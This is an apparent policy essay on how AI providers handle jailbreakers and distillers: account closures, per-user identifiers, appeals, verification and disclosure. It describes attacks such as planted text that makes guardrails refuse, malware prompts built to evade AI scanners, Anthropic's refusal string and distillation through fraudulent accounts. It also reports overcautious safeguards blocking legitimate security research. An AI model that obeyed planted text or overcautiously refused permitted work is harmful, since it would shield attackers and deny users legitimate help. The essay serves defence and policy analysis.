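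The main objection is that the provider would also deceive honest users. On an ordinary day in the second section's invented example, a provider that answered every flagged request with a decoy would give false information to more than ten honest users for each attacker. The biologist would be worse off with a convincing false answer than with a refusal, because she might plan an experiment around the false answer. A doctor or a worker handling a toxic chemical could injure someone by following a decoy.

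Because of these harms, the provider needs to be more certain that a user is an attacker before sending a decoy. If a decoy did 500 units of harm to an honest user and 50 units of good against an attacker, the formula from the second section would put the threshold at 500/550, or about 91%. A single flag justifies far less certainty than that. The calculation also leaves out the effect on everyone else. Customers who know that a provider sometimes lies to people it suspects have reason to doubt its correct answers too, particularly in the subjects where its classifiers make the most mistakes.

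A provider could send decoys only to accounts that a human reviewer has confirmed as hostile. Few honest users would then receive one, but the provider would also have enough evidence to close those accounts. A decoy would justify the remaining risk only if misleading the attacker for a few more days did more good than making them open a new account.

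## Who should lose access, and how do they get it back?

A provider that decides to cut off an attacker rarely knows who the attacker is. It can see a conversation, an access key or an account, but an account may have many users or be one of thousands that the same person controls.

### What the provider can close

Suppose a company sells a study app to 10,000 students. The app sends their questions to a language model using an API key, a secret code that the model's provider uses to identify which customer to bill. The key belongs to the company's account with the provider, usually called an organisation. One student writes a program that sends thousands of jailbreak attempts through the app.

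| What the provider closes | How the attacker can continue | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Start another one | Nobody |
| The end user | Sign up to the app again | Anyone who shares the login |
| The API key | Wait for the company to install a new key | All the other students, until then |
| The organisation | Move to another app | All the other students and the company's own staff |
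| A cluster of linked accounts | Use accounts the provider hasn't linked | Honest customers who share a payment card, internet address or reseller with the attacker |

Blocking the end user is clearly the right choice here, but the provider can block one student only if each request from the app identifies the student who sent it. Closing the conversation hardly slows a program, which can open a new one in a second. Closing the organisation's account stops the student but also cuts off 9,999 others, and it would let anyone with a login deliberately get the app shut down.

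What the provider should close depends on who is attacking. Someone who registered an organisation in order to attack can create new keys and users, so the provider has to close the whole organisation. If a thief has stolen a company's key, closing that key stops the thief, and the company can carry on with a new one. When one attacker has registered hundreds of organisations, the provider needs to find most of them, or the attacker will move the work to the ones it missed.

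### The distillation campaigns against Claude

Anthropic has faced this last problem. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

The developers were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, which is distillation, not jailbreaking. Most of the requests would have looked harmless one at a time. But in both cases, the provider has to work out which accounts belong together and whether closing them will achieve anything. Closures should hurt distillers more, since they need working accounts for as long as they are collecting answers, while a jailbreaker who has found a universal jailbreak may need only one more account.

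| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's public product plans |

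Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Some of this evidence shows that accounts belong together, which is all a provider needs to close a cluster. The evidence of who was behind the accounts matters more for a public accusation or a lawsuit.

The 24,000 accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each with Claude, which a busy programmer could easily match. They stood out as a group because hundreds of accounts sent thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

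The developers got many of these accounts through proxy services, which resell access to models. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, the network replaced it. At $5 per account, the price invented in the section on charges, closing the entire network at once would cost its operator $100,000. Closing a few accounts a day would cost the operator very little and might reveal how the accounts were detected. But closing the network would also cut off the unrelated customers, who may not have known that their reseller broke Anthropic's rules.

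Anthropic says it built detectors for coordinated accounts, shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the three routes fraudsters had exploited most often. It didn't publish how many accounts it closed or how many of those belonged to honest customers.

In February, Anthropic linked Moonshot to hundreds of accounts. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that by September Anthropic was attributing 5,380 accounts and more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, all between May and July. Better detection could explain part of the increase, but the February closures clearly didn't end the activity. Some of the traffic from these fraudulent accounts allegedly came from Moonshot's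 own customers, whose questions it had begun passing to Claude without telling them.

Attackers can also change how much they send through each account. *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (蕃新聞, 2026) reports that Anthropic told two US senators in June that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, or about 26 per account per day. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026) gives a later count, in which traffic attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. A daily limit per account that caught those in the second count would have missed most of those in the first.

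All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC's requests for comment, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that stopping such fraud completely would be very hard but that slowing it was worth the effort. It is reasonable to judge account closures in general by whether they slow abuse, even if they don't stop it completely.

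### Telling the provider which user sent a request

The study app from the earlier example can protect its honest students by attaching a student identifier to every request. With OpenAI's API, the developer hashes each student's email address or user name and sends the hash in a field called the safety identifier. OpenAI can then see that one student sent 5,000 suspicious requests without learning the student's name.

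A whole company can lose access if its requests don't include identifiers for individual users. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, when an organisation's requests to GPT-5 or a later model repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

Identifiers let OpenAI act against one user. It may first delay that user's answers while it runs extra checks. If it is highly confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks the identifier, and every later request with that identifier returns an error. OpenAI currently applies these restrictions to suspicious biological or chemical activity.

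An identifier also makes flags easier to interpret. If the app's 10,000 students each send 20 honest requests a day and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of those requests, the company gets about 200 false flags a day. A provider that counted flags per organisation might well suspect the company of an attack. But if the false flags are independent, there is only about a 1% chance that even one student gets three or more in a day.

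OpenAI's *Safety best practices* says only that identifiers "reduce the chance" that one user's misuse disrupts access for everyone else. The organisation can still lose access after repeated violations. OpenAI also expects the app to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which is hard if they only need another email address. For visitors who haven't logged in, the app can send a session identifier, but an attacker can get a new one by starting another session.

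The provider also has to trust the app to identify its users honestly. An attacker who runs the app can invent a new identifier for every request, so no identifier collects enough flags to justify blocking it. OpenAI therefore has good reason to keep the power to cut off the whole organisation. It could also check whether an organisation's suspicious requests come from a few long-standing users or from hundreds of new ones.

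Identifiers are voluntary, and some requests reach the provider through another company. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how an app can send identifiers through Vercel's service to providers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* warns that requests sent through its service without a user field share one identity for the whole account. The developer of a small app may not discover this until one user's behaviour has affected all the others.

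Blocking one user does the least harm to other people. Its most serious weakness is that OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a wrongful block may be the hardest mistake to correct. If OpenAI wrongly blocks the biologist from the earlier sections, the app could give her a new identifier, but OpenAI asks apps not to let blocked users get new ones.

### Getting an account back

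Customers who hold their own accounts can appeal. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức described the routes at three providers in October 2026:

- OpenAI accepts appeals through a link in the suspension email or a form on its website.
- Google tells Gemini users to follow the instructions in the email or notice about the restriction, and has separate forms for some developer tools.
- Anthropic has an appeal form that users reach by logging in with the suspended account, if the system lets them.

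The providers have no common deadline for deciding appeals. Opening a new account before the decision may break their rules and weaken the appeal, so an honest customer may have to stop work while an attacker opens another account. Google can sometimes extend its restrictions to the user's whole Google account, so a suspension over a Gemini prompt could also affect email and stored files.

Kiến Thức advises users to export their data regularly while their accounts still work. A provider could make this unnecessary by letting suspended customers log in to download old conversations and reclaim unused credit. This would greatly reduce the harm to wrongly suspended customers while giving attackers almost nothing.

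Well-known customers may get their accounts back faster. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of the AI agent platform OpenClaw, over "suspicious signals" in his account. He posted the suspension email publicly and had his account back within hours, according to Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours*. Anthropic hadn't officially explained the suspension. The publicity may not have caused the reversal, but a customer with few followers could not have sought publicity in the same way.

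### The "Cyber Abuse" suspension

In October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who posts under the name log4j. About two days earlier, log4j had begun a widely read series of posts about taking control of their own Samsung television to find out what data it collected. The researcher published OpenAI's email, which gave the reason as "Cyber Abuse" and included an appeal button. The email didn't identify any specific activity, according to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026).

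The rest of the story comes mostly from log4j, who says they never used OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities, only to reverse-engineer software (work out how a finished program operates) on their own machine. They also say the closure cost them about $500, and they blame a primitive classifier. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which activity it flagged.

The account may have been closed over work unrelated to the television, and the timing may be a coincidence. Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* reports as fact that log4j used OpenAI's tools to hack the television, but log4j's post about the closure didn't mention the television.

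Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, gave the researcher's version some support. He wrote on X that users shouldn't lose their accounts just for reverse-engineering devices, that the blocks were largely accidental, and that OpenAI was fixing the problem, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. He was describing the restrictions in general, so his comments don't show that OpenAI was wrong about this account.

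Other users described similar closures, but their appeals went very differently. CafeF reports that one received a form-letter rejection in less than an hour, while another got an account back about 20 minutes after appealing several times. Nobody has verified these stories, and OpenAI hasn't published figures on such closures. Useful figures would include how many customers appealed, how many succeeded and how long they waited. The number of successful appeals would still understate the number of mistakes, because some honest customers don't bother to appeal.

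An email that names only a category is hard to answer, because someone who has worked on twenty programs can't tell which one caused the problem or explain why it was legitimate. A provider could give the date of the flagged work and describe it in a sentence without revealing how its classifier works. An attacker would learn a little more from this than from the category alone, but the attacker already knows which accounts the provider closed.

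The closure also pushed log4j towards models that no provider monitors. They were already building a set of computers to run AI at home and bought three more to finish it. Matt Brown, a security consultant quoted by IBTimes UK, said overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to do the same. He used GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, to find hidden commands in his gas monitor. Attackers can switch to such models too, so closing an account over this kind of work may prevent less harm than the provider expects.

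### Does verifying users solve the problem?

Providers can reduce mistakes of this kind by identifying which users are specialists. OpenAI has offered Trusted Access for Cyber since February 2026. CafeF explains that verified defenders in the programme get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or reverse-engineer software. Its second programme, Daybreak, is for vetted cyber defenders, and the "Red" tier includes a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's own tests, that model completed 95% of advanced security requests, such as building a chain of exploits, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. OpenAI also has a special access programme for life-science researchers whose work depends on a less restricted version of its services.

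Such a programme would help the biologist a lot if it accepted her. In the second section's example, a rule based on three flags caught about 1,985 honest specialists and 50 attackers. Suppose a programme accepts 80% of the 2,500 specialists and 10% of the attackers, and the provider exempts its members from the rule. The rule would catch about 397 specialists and 45 attackers, so verification would prevent four-fifths of the wrongful suspensions.

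Verification solves the false-positive problem for specialists who can pass the check, but it may make the problem worse for those who can't. Attackers would make up about 10% of the accounts caught, up from 2.5%, so the provider might reasonably treat everyone in that group more harshly. The specialists left in it would include students, independent researchers and people who, like log4j, work under a pseudonym. They may be no more dangerous than the programme's members, just less able to prove who they are.

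If this were a cyber programme that gave its members GPT-5.6-Cyber, each of the five attackers who got in would have a 95% chance of getting an advanced request completed, compared with 1.5% for each of the 45 outside. If everyone sent the same number of requests and nobody used a jailbreak, the five would get about seven times as many completed as the 45 combined. The provider should therefore keep monitoring verified users, and could have a reviewer check their flags before restricting their access.

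Attackers have good reason to target these programmes. Anthropic found fraudsters exploiting educational, research and start-up accounts, which were meant for trustworthy users with unusual needs. An attacker could also steal a verified researcher's login. An identity check shows who opened an account, but not what they intend to do or who is using it now.

Verification may be more useful for making accounts expensive to replace. In the section on charges, an attacker who lost each $5 account after 100 tries paid $52.80 per success. If each account instead cost $200 because it needed a convincing identity, each success would cost $2,002.80. That would deter many attackers, but only if the provider checked everyone, including honest customers who don't want to hand over identity documents to ask ordinary questions.

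### Protecting people who test safeguards

Safety researchers need more than access to specialist answers, because their work involves attempting jailbreaks. Any good detector would flag FAR.AI's 60,000 first-round requests per model as an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that searching for harmful outputs breaks providers' usage policies. Safe harbours, which are promises not to punish good-faith security research, may not protect these researchers, because many companies explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

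OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and agree not to discuss their findings without permission. Anthropic has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing such an agreement, and can tell other affected companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay for it. Other companies may not respond to a report. Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025, including a redacted example of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

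Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every provider to accept reports all year, publish its standards for judging severity, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the provider has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would verify researchers' identities, grade their reports and notify every affected company at once. It would resemble CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has both direct experience of the problem and an interest in better treatment for testers.

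These proposals mainly make it safer to report a jailbreak, but a researcher could still lose an account while looking for one. A researcher whose identity the clearinghouse has verified could register an account for testing, with a stated period and number of requests, and the provider could agree to contact the researcher before closing it. The provider could still stop the tests if the account was used to collect dangerous answers well beyond what was needed to prove that a jailbreak worked.

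Registration, however, lets a provider see which accounts belong to testers. If the provider applied stricter safeguards to those accounts, the results would be weak evidence of what an anonymous attacker could do. Researchers would need a promise that registered accounts get the same safeguards as everyone else's, and might want to check this with a few unregistered accounts.

### Sharing information about attackers

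An attacker banned by one company can move to another. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, found that banned groups increasingly used more than one company's models. A warning from another company can therefore be valuable. Another report in the series describes how a tip from an industry partner led OpenAI to find and ban accounts linked to North Korean hackers.

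The main formal arrangement is an information-sharing agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as information about possible attackers, and dangerous model capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum plans to invite other AI companies to take part. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) adds, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies use the Forum to share information about distillation.

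It is hard to tell how much this helps because the Forum's update gives no figures for how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they shared them, or how many attacks they stopped as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the channel. They also note that the confidentiality agreements for paid jailbreak reports don't clearly allow a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

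Providers can share a jailbreak with little risk to honest users, because each company can test it and decide how to block it. Sharing a suspected attacker's identity is riskier. If one provider wrongly suspends the biologist and passes her details to three others, she could lose access to four services over one mistake. The other providers might also treat the first suspension as independent evidence, even though it rests on the same mistaken flags. A company that receives such a tip should therefore look for signs of an attack in its own logs before it acts, and a company that reverses a suspension should tell every provider it warned.

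## Can attackers turn these responses against honest users?

Every response described so far harms some honest users by mistake. An attacker can cause those mistakes on purpose by making another customer's requests or account look like part of an attack. The customer then loses access even though the defences are working as designed.

### Locking out an account's owner

Websites have long had this problem with login lockouts. To stop a program from guessing a password, a site may lock an account after, say, five wrong tries. But anyone who knows the user name can then lock out the owner by typing five wrong passwords. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a software security non-profit, warns designers about this. It also advises them to count failures by account rather than by internet address, because an attacker can guess from many addresses. This stops more guessing, but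 it also counts a stranger's failures against the owner.

Making the lockout temporary solves only part of the problem. OWASP's *WSTG*, an older testing guide, suggests lockouts of 5 to 30 minutes may be a good compromise. With five-minute lockouts, an attacker's program could easily keep an account locked all day by entering 1,440 wrong passwords. But the owner can get back in within five minutes of the attack ending, without appealing to anyone. US government guidance reproduced in CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts* says most automatic lockouts are temporary because of the risk of denial of service.

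NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency, relies more on slowing the attacker down. A site must still disable a password or other login method after at most 100 failures in a row. The limit can be that high because 100 guesses at a six-digit code have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. To stop an attacker from using up the 100 tries, the site can require a test for bots, impose a wait that grows from 30 seconds to an hour, or look for an unusual IP address, location or browser. A successful login should reset the count. If the waits averaged half an hour, an attacker would need about two days to reach 100 failures, so an owner who logged in every day would prevent the lockout.

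But if the wait applies to everyone who tries to log in to the account, the attacker's failed attempts also delay the owner. The site therefore has to recognise the owner, for example by her usual browser, or give her another way in. OWASP suggests letting owners log in through the forgotten-password process while the account is locked.

Language-model accounts are harder to abuse like this. A stranger can't send jailbreaks in the name of the biologist from the earlier sections just by knowing her email address. The attacker first has to insert text into her requests or send requests through an account she depends on.

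### Making a safeguard block harmless requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested attacks that insert text into the victim's requests or corrupt the model. They counted how many harmless prompts, including general questions, programming tasks and maths problems, the safeguards blocked under attack.

They considered four kinds of attacker. Two can insert text into the victim's requests, for instance by changing a prompt template (the standard wording that an app wraps around each question). One of these can also inspect the safeguard's parameters, while the other can only send it queries and read the replies. The third can fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). The fourth can fine-tune the model and insert a trigger sentence into requests.

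The table gives the share of harmless requests blocked. Llama Guard 3 is a safety classifier that Meta lets anyone download. The ranges cover different positions for the inserted text and different restrictions on it.

| Attacker's access | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert text and inspect the safeguard | 81.8–98.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Insert text and query the safeguard | 51.3–86.6% | 15.5–52.7% | 12.0–15.5% |
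| Fine-tune on 10 doctored examples | Not tested | 57.4% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tune on 20 and insert a trigger | Not tested | 77.8% | 12.5% |

In one version of the first attack, an inserted text of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of harmless requests. A version without openly toxic words was longer but blocked 97.6%, so a simple list of forbidden words wouldn't catch it. Averaged over all seven versions, the attack blocked about 76% of requests on the first Llama Guard and 93% on Llama Guard 3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the developers had paid too little attention to deliberately caused false positives.

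Commercial models resisted the attack much better, particularly GPT-4o. A text developed against Llama Guard 3 also caused Llama Guard 2, a closely related model, to block 65.8% of requests, but GPT-4o blocked only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects the newer models, but this is doubtful for GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage before it answers. The headline figure of 78% for ChatGPT applies only to GPT-3.5, and only when the attacker had both corrupted the model and inserted a trigger.

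Two existing defences made the attack less successful, but with either one, the safeguard caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of safe ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary protection against hacking and phishing, and a manual check of the whole system if a user notices many failed requests.

This advice makes sense because the attacker must first alter the victim's requests or the model. Zhang and colleagues' examples of how this could happen include a flaw in the victim's software, a malicious prompt template that the victim downloads, and a dishonest employee. Someone with that much access could often do something worse than cause refusals, such as read the requests. But refusals are less conspicuous than a crash, and the victim may well blame the provider.

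Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these tests on the safeguards of 2026, but newer research shows that superficial features can still cause refusals. According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), safety-trained models tend to associate words such as "kill" with refusing, whatever the user means. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes the same problem in separate jailbreak detectors. These refusals are accidental, and the first paper tested small open models, so neither result shows how easily an attacker could cause refusals in Claude or GPT-6 Astra. The nearest recent attack, in *From Shield to Target* (2026), exhausts a guardrail's computing capacity instead of making it misjudge a request.

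### Text the user never typed

An attacker could trigger these responses without access to the victim's computer by planting text where the victim's model will read it. In its help article for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic says that its safety checks also review the model's memory and content from connectors, which link Claude to other services. Text that the user has never seen can therefore trigger a fallback. If planted text got into the memory, it might cause fallbacks in later conversations too, although this is an inference rather than a reported case.

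Researchers have mostly studied this problem in retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents for each question and pass the most relevant ones to a language model. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed, on several models, that a single planted "blocker" document could make such a system refuse a particular question. Blocker documents designed using only queries to the system were easy to detect, and the paper left open whether one document could block a whole class of questions.

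*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) used the model's safeguards more directly. Its planted documents contained simple jailbreak attempts, and the attacker wanted these to fail. When the system retrieved one of these documents for an honest user's question, the model recognised the attempt and refused to answer. Better jailbreak detection could make this attack more effective.

Users who get a refusal at least know that something went wrong. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies attacks that make a retrieval system give evasive answers instead. A developer who counted only refusals would miss these attacks, and users might assume that the documents didn't contain the answer.

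### Malware that tries to make AI scanners refuse

Attackers have begun to plant text of this kind in malware because security companies now use language models to analyse suspicious files. In August 2026, the security company ESET described a malicious script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used against targets in Ukraine. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), the script contained a comment about nuclear weapons that had no function in the code. ESET believes the comment was meant to stop an AI system from analysing the rest of the script.

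A North Korea-linked program for Apple computers instead contained 38 fake system messages about expired tokens, memory errors and other faults, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*. The messages were meant to make an AI tool abort or refuse its analysis. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, calls the techniques that malware authors are developing for this purpose "AI-analysis evasion".

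These reports describe what the attackers were trying to do but give no success rates. If the trick works, the safeguard against misuse prevents the analyst from getting an answer, and a security system that treats "no verdict" as "no threat" would let the malware through.

The analyst can counter the trick by treating a refusal as a warning. In an invented example, a scanner checks a million files, of which 1,000 are malicious. A tenth of the malicious files contain planted text that makes the model refuse, as do 1 in 100,000 of the harmless ones. The model refuses about 110 files, 100 of them malicious. Sending every refused file to a person or a conventional scanner would take little work and catch all 100. Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice-president for artificial intelligence, told Help Net Security that such additional layers may be cheaper and more reliable than solving every problem with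 complex AI models.

### Anthropic's refusal-test string

Anthropic published a string of characters meant to make Claude refuse, so that developers could test how their software handles refusals. The string could also work when Claude read it in a stranger's file or web page, so for a time anyone could stop Claude without writing anything that looked dangerous.

*The Refusal String Attack* (2026) describes an attack on an AI agent that regularly read its own discussion page on Wikipedia. Someone put the refusal string on that page, and every scheduled session that read it stopped. Finding the cause took 12 hours, partly because the logs showed usage policy violations, which suggested that the agent had misbehaved. This account is weak evidence for the details because the agent, which runs on Claude, wrote it. The attack was easy, though, since anyone with a Wikipedia account can edit such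 a page.

The blogger Aphyr, in *Blocking Claude*, described a more defensible use. He added the string to every page of his site after getting a lot of spam written by language models. In his tests, Claude ignored the string in ordinary text and reacted only when it was formatted as code. When he asked Claude about one of his pages, the app paused the chat and displayed a message that safety filters had flagged it. A site owner has a fair claim to keep language models away from his writing, but a rule against reading the page would have achieved that without interrupting a conversation that might also have covered other subjects.

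The refusals could continue after the visit to the page. Anthropic's 2025 documentation told developers to remove or change the refused turn to stop them. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that an app that stored the conversation and resent it with each question could stay broken until someone cleaned the history. If a company used Claude to check messages for rule violations, an employee could also avoid the check by adding the string to a message, which would make Claude refuse.

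Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026. A safer design would put the test signal in a part of the request that only the developer can write, so that web pages could not imitate it. The patch removed an unusually reliable method, but planted text can still trigger a classifier through its content.

### Confining a block to the text that caused it

The harm from planted text depends heavily on how long the block lasts. Suppose 1 in 20 questions to a company's assistant retrieves a planted document, and each conversation has 15 questions. If the system drops the document after each refusal, the attacker spoils 5% of the answers. If the document stays in the conversation and blocks everything after it, about 54% of conversations are blocked at some point, and the attacker spoils about 32% of all answers.

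A provider can avoid most of this harm by recording where each piece of text came from. When a classifier blocks a request, the provider can rerun the classifier on the user's own words and on each document separately. If only one document triggers the block, the system can answer from the rest and tell the user which document it left out. The user needs to know about the omission, because otherwise an attacker could hide a legitimate article by posting a comment under it that triggers the block. If the system can isolate the planted passage, it can keep the rest of the article.

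This checking adds little overhead because only blocked requests need it. It also gives attackers little help because the main model never works on the text the classifier flagged. However, parts that look harmless separately may be harmful together, so the system should also check the final request before sending it.

It's harder to decide whether the block should count against the user's account. If blocks caused by documents never counted, attackers would put their own jailbreaks in files and blame someone else for them, but counting every such block would let a hostile web page damage the record of everyone whose model read it. The provider could reasonably ignore the first block caused by a public page, give a little weight to one caused by a file the user uploaded, and give full weight to one caused by words the user typed. An attacker could still exploit the lighter treatment for a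 while, but repeated blocks from many different files would look suspicious.

### Getting another organisation suspended

An attacker might also get a business cut off by abusing its public chatbot. This is an inference from the providers' published rules, not a documented attack. If a furniture shop's chatbot doesn't require a login, a rival could use it to send hundreds of requests about dangerous pathogens. The requests would reach the provider under the shop's API key, and the shop would pay for the tokens.

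OpenAI usually emails a warning seven days before it ends an organisation's access, which gives the shop some protection. The rival would have to keep up the attack for more than a week, and the shop would have time to add per-user identifiers or block the rival's requests. The danger is greater for a small business that doesn't read the email or has no developer to act on it.

The provider can decide better by asking separately whether the requests are hostile and whether the organisation is responsible. Suppose it is 95% sure that the requests are part of an attack, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the shop is behind the attack. It should then be only 28.5% sure that the shop is an attacker. With the invented figures in the second section, that is enough to justify switching the account to a weaker model, but well below the 61% needed to suspend it.

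An even milder response would fit this case better. The provider could block all biology requests from the shop and nothing else. The shop's real customers would hardly notice, because they are asking about tables. The same restriction would seriously harm a medical publisher, so the provider would have to compare the hostile traffic with what the organisation normally sends. A sudden burst of requests on an unrelated subject, from visitors who had never used the chatbot before, suggests an outsider is responsible.

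The shop can also protect itself without waiting for the provider. It can limit how many messages each visitor sends and use a small classifier to reject questions unrelated to furniture before they reach the provider. These measures would stop crude abuse and save the shop money, though a determined rival could disguise the requests.

### Running up someone else's bill

Anthropic's charge for refusals in biology and two other categories creates a related risk, because the organisation whose key sends the request pays. An attacker might deliberately run up another organisation's charges. This is an inference, but people already use up other customers' allowances. *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* (Montti, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic about hackers who hijack accounts and drain their usage. These hackers may only want free access to Claude,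 but the account owners still lose their usage.

For an attacker who only wants to waste a victim's money, triggering billed refusals is less effective than asking ordinary questions. At the prices and request sizes used in the section on charges, exhausting a $500 monthly cap on the furniture shop's chatbot would take 62,500 refusals at 0.8 cents each, or about 17,900 ordinary answers at 2.8 cents each. Under the limits on Anthropic's lowest standard tier, the refusals would take just over two hours and the answers about an hour and a half. Ordinary questions would also attract less attention.

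Charging for refused requests mainly removes a protection they used to have, and an app that exposes its key publicly was already at risk. Once the attacker reaches the cap, the shop's chatbot may stop working until the next month. The shop can reduce the damage with a daily budget and a smaller allowance for each visitor.

Refusals also count against the customer's rate limits, so an attacker could block honest users before running up a large bill. At 1,000 input tokens each, 500 refusals a minute would use up the shop's entire input limit on that tier. Fallback has a similar weakness, because if the weaker model has reached its own rate limit, the API returns the original refusal without trying that model. An attacker who triggered enough fallbacks through the chatbot could therefore leave other visitors with refusals instead of fallback answers. Anthropic advises developers to set the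 weaker model's limits high enough for the number of refusals they expect, but a deliberate attack could easily exceed an estimate based on ordinary traffic.

Charging for refusals is less fair when an attacker has planted text, because the victim pays for a refusal that someone else caused. Suppose a sentence planted in a long file of research papers causes an early refusal in a billed category, at the $1.60 per refusal calculated earlier for such files. A laboratory that asked 50 questions about the file in a day would pay $80 and get no answers. The lost day of work would probably cost it more than the refusals.

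The provider could waive the charge when a document, rather than the user's own words, triggered the refusal. It could also stop charging for repeated refusals caused by the same passage and tell the customer which file to remove. Attackers would then have some reason to move their jailbreaks into files. A daily limit on waived charges would prevent them from failing thousands of times for free, while still allowing enough waivers to cover most honest accidents.

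### Provoking stricter safeguards for everyone

An attacker who wanted to disrupt the service could also do so without getting any useful answers, if the campaign led the provider to tighten its safeguards for all customers. This is again an inference. In the fourth section's example, lowering the threshold during a campaign of 10,000 attacks an hour blocked 900 more honest requests an hour.

The attack might be cheap. If the model refused all 10,000 requests and the provider charged 0.8 cents for each, the attacker would pay $80 an hour, or about 9 cents for every honest request blocked. If the provider closed each account after 100 tries, the attacker would also need 100 new accounts an hour. At an invented price of $5 per account, the total would be $580 an hour, or about 64 cents per blocked request. Closing accounts quickly therefore protects honest users from this kind of attack too,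 if the accounts belong to the attacker.

A provider can avoid much of the problem by responding to successful attacks instead of attempted ones. If the existing classifier blocks all ten thousand copies of an old jailbreak, a stricter one won't stop any more of them. The provider should lower the threshold only if harmful answers are getting through and the new threshold would have stopped them. It should also check how harmful those answers are, because an attacker might deliberately use requests that barely break the rules.

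A jailbreak report could lead a provider to tighten its safeguards, just as attack traffic could. After the June report from Amazon's researchers, Anthropic trained a classifier that also blocked ordinary coding work more often. Those researchers weren't trying to harm other customers, but a malicious person could do so by sending the provider an exaggerated report. Repeating the reported work with weaker models, as Anthropic did, is a good way to measure the real danger. The provider then has to let the result affect how much it tightens its safeguards, which may be difficult under political pressure.

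If stricter safeguards are necessary, the provider can apply them first to suspect accounts, or only to requests that resemble the campaign. It could also spare customers with long, clean records, but new customers would then bear more of the harm, and attackers would have more reason to steal old accounts. Anthropic says it is already factoring "account trust signals" into its work on reducing mistaken blocks, though it doesn't explain how.

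An expiry date limits how much an attacker can achieve with one burst of traffic. If the stricter threshold blocks 900 additional honest requests an hour and expires after six hours, it blocks 5,400 in total. If it stays in place for 90 days, it blocks about 1.9 million. The attacker can attack again when the measure expires, but has to keep paying for new traffic and accounts. Expiry gives less protection against the contaminated retraining described earlier.

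### Testing for induced false positives

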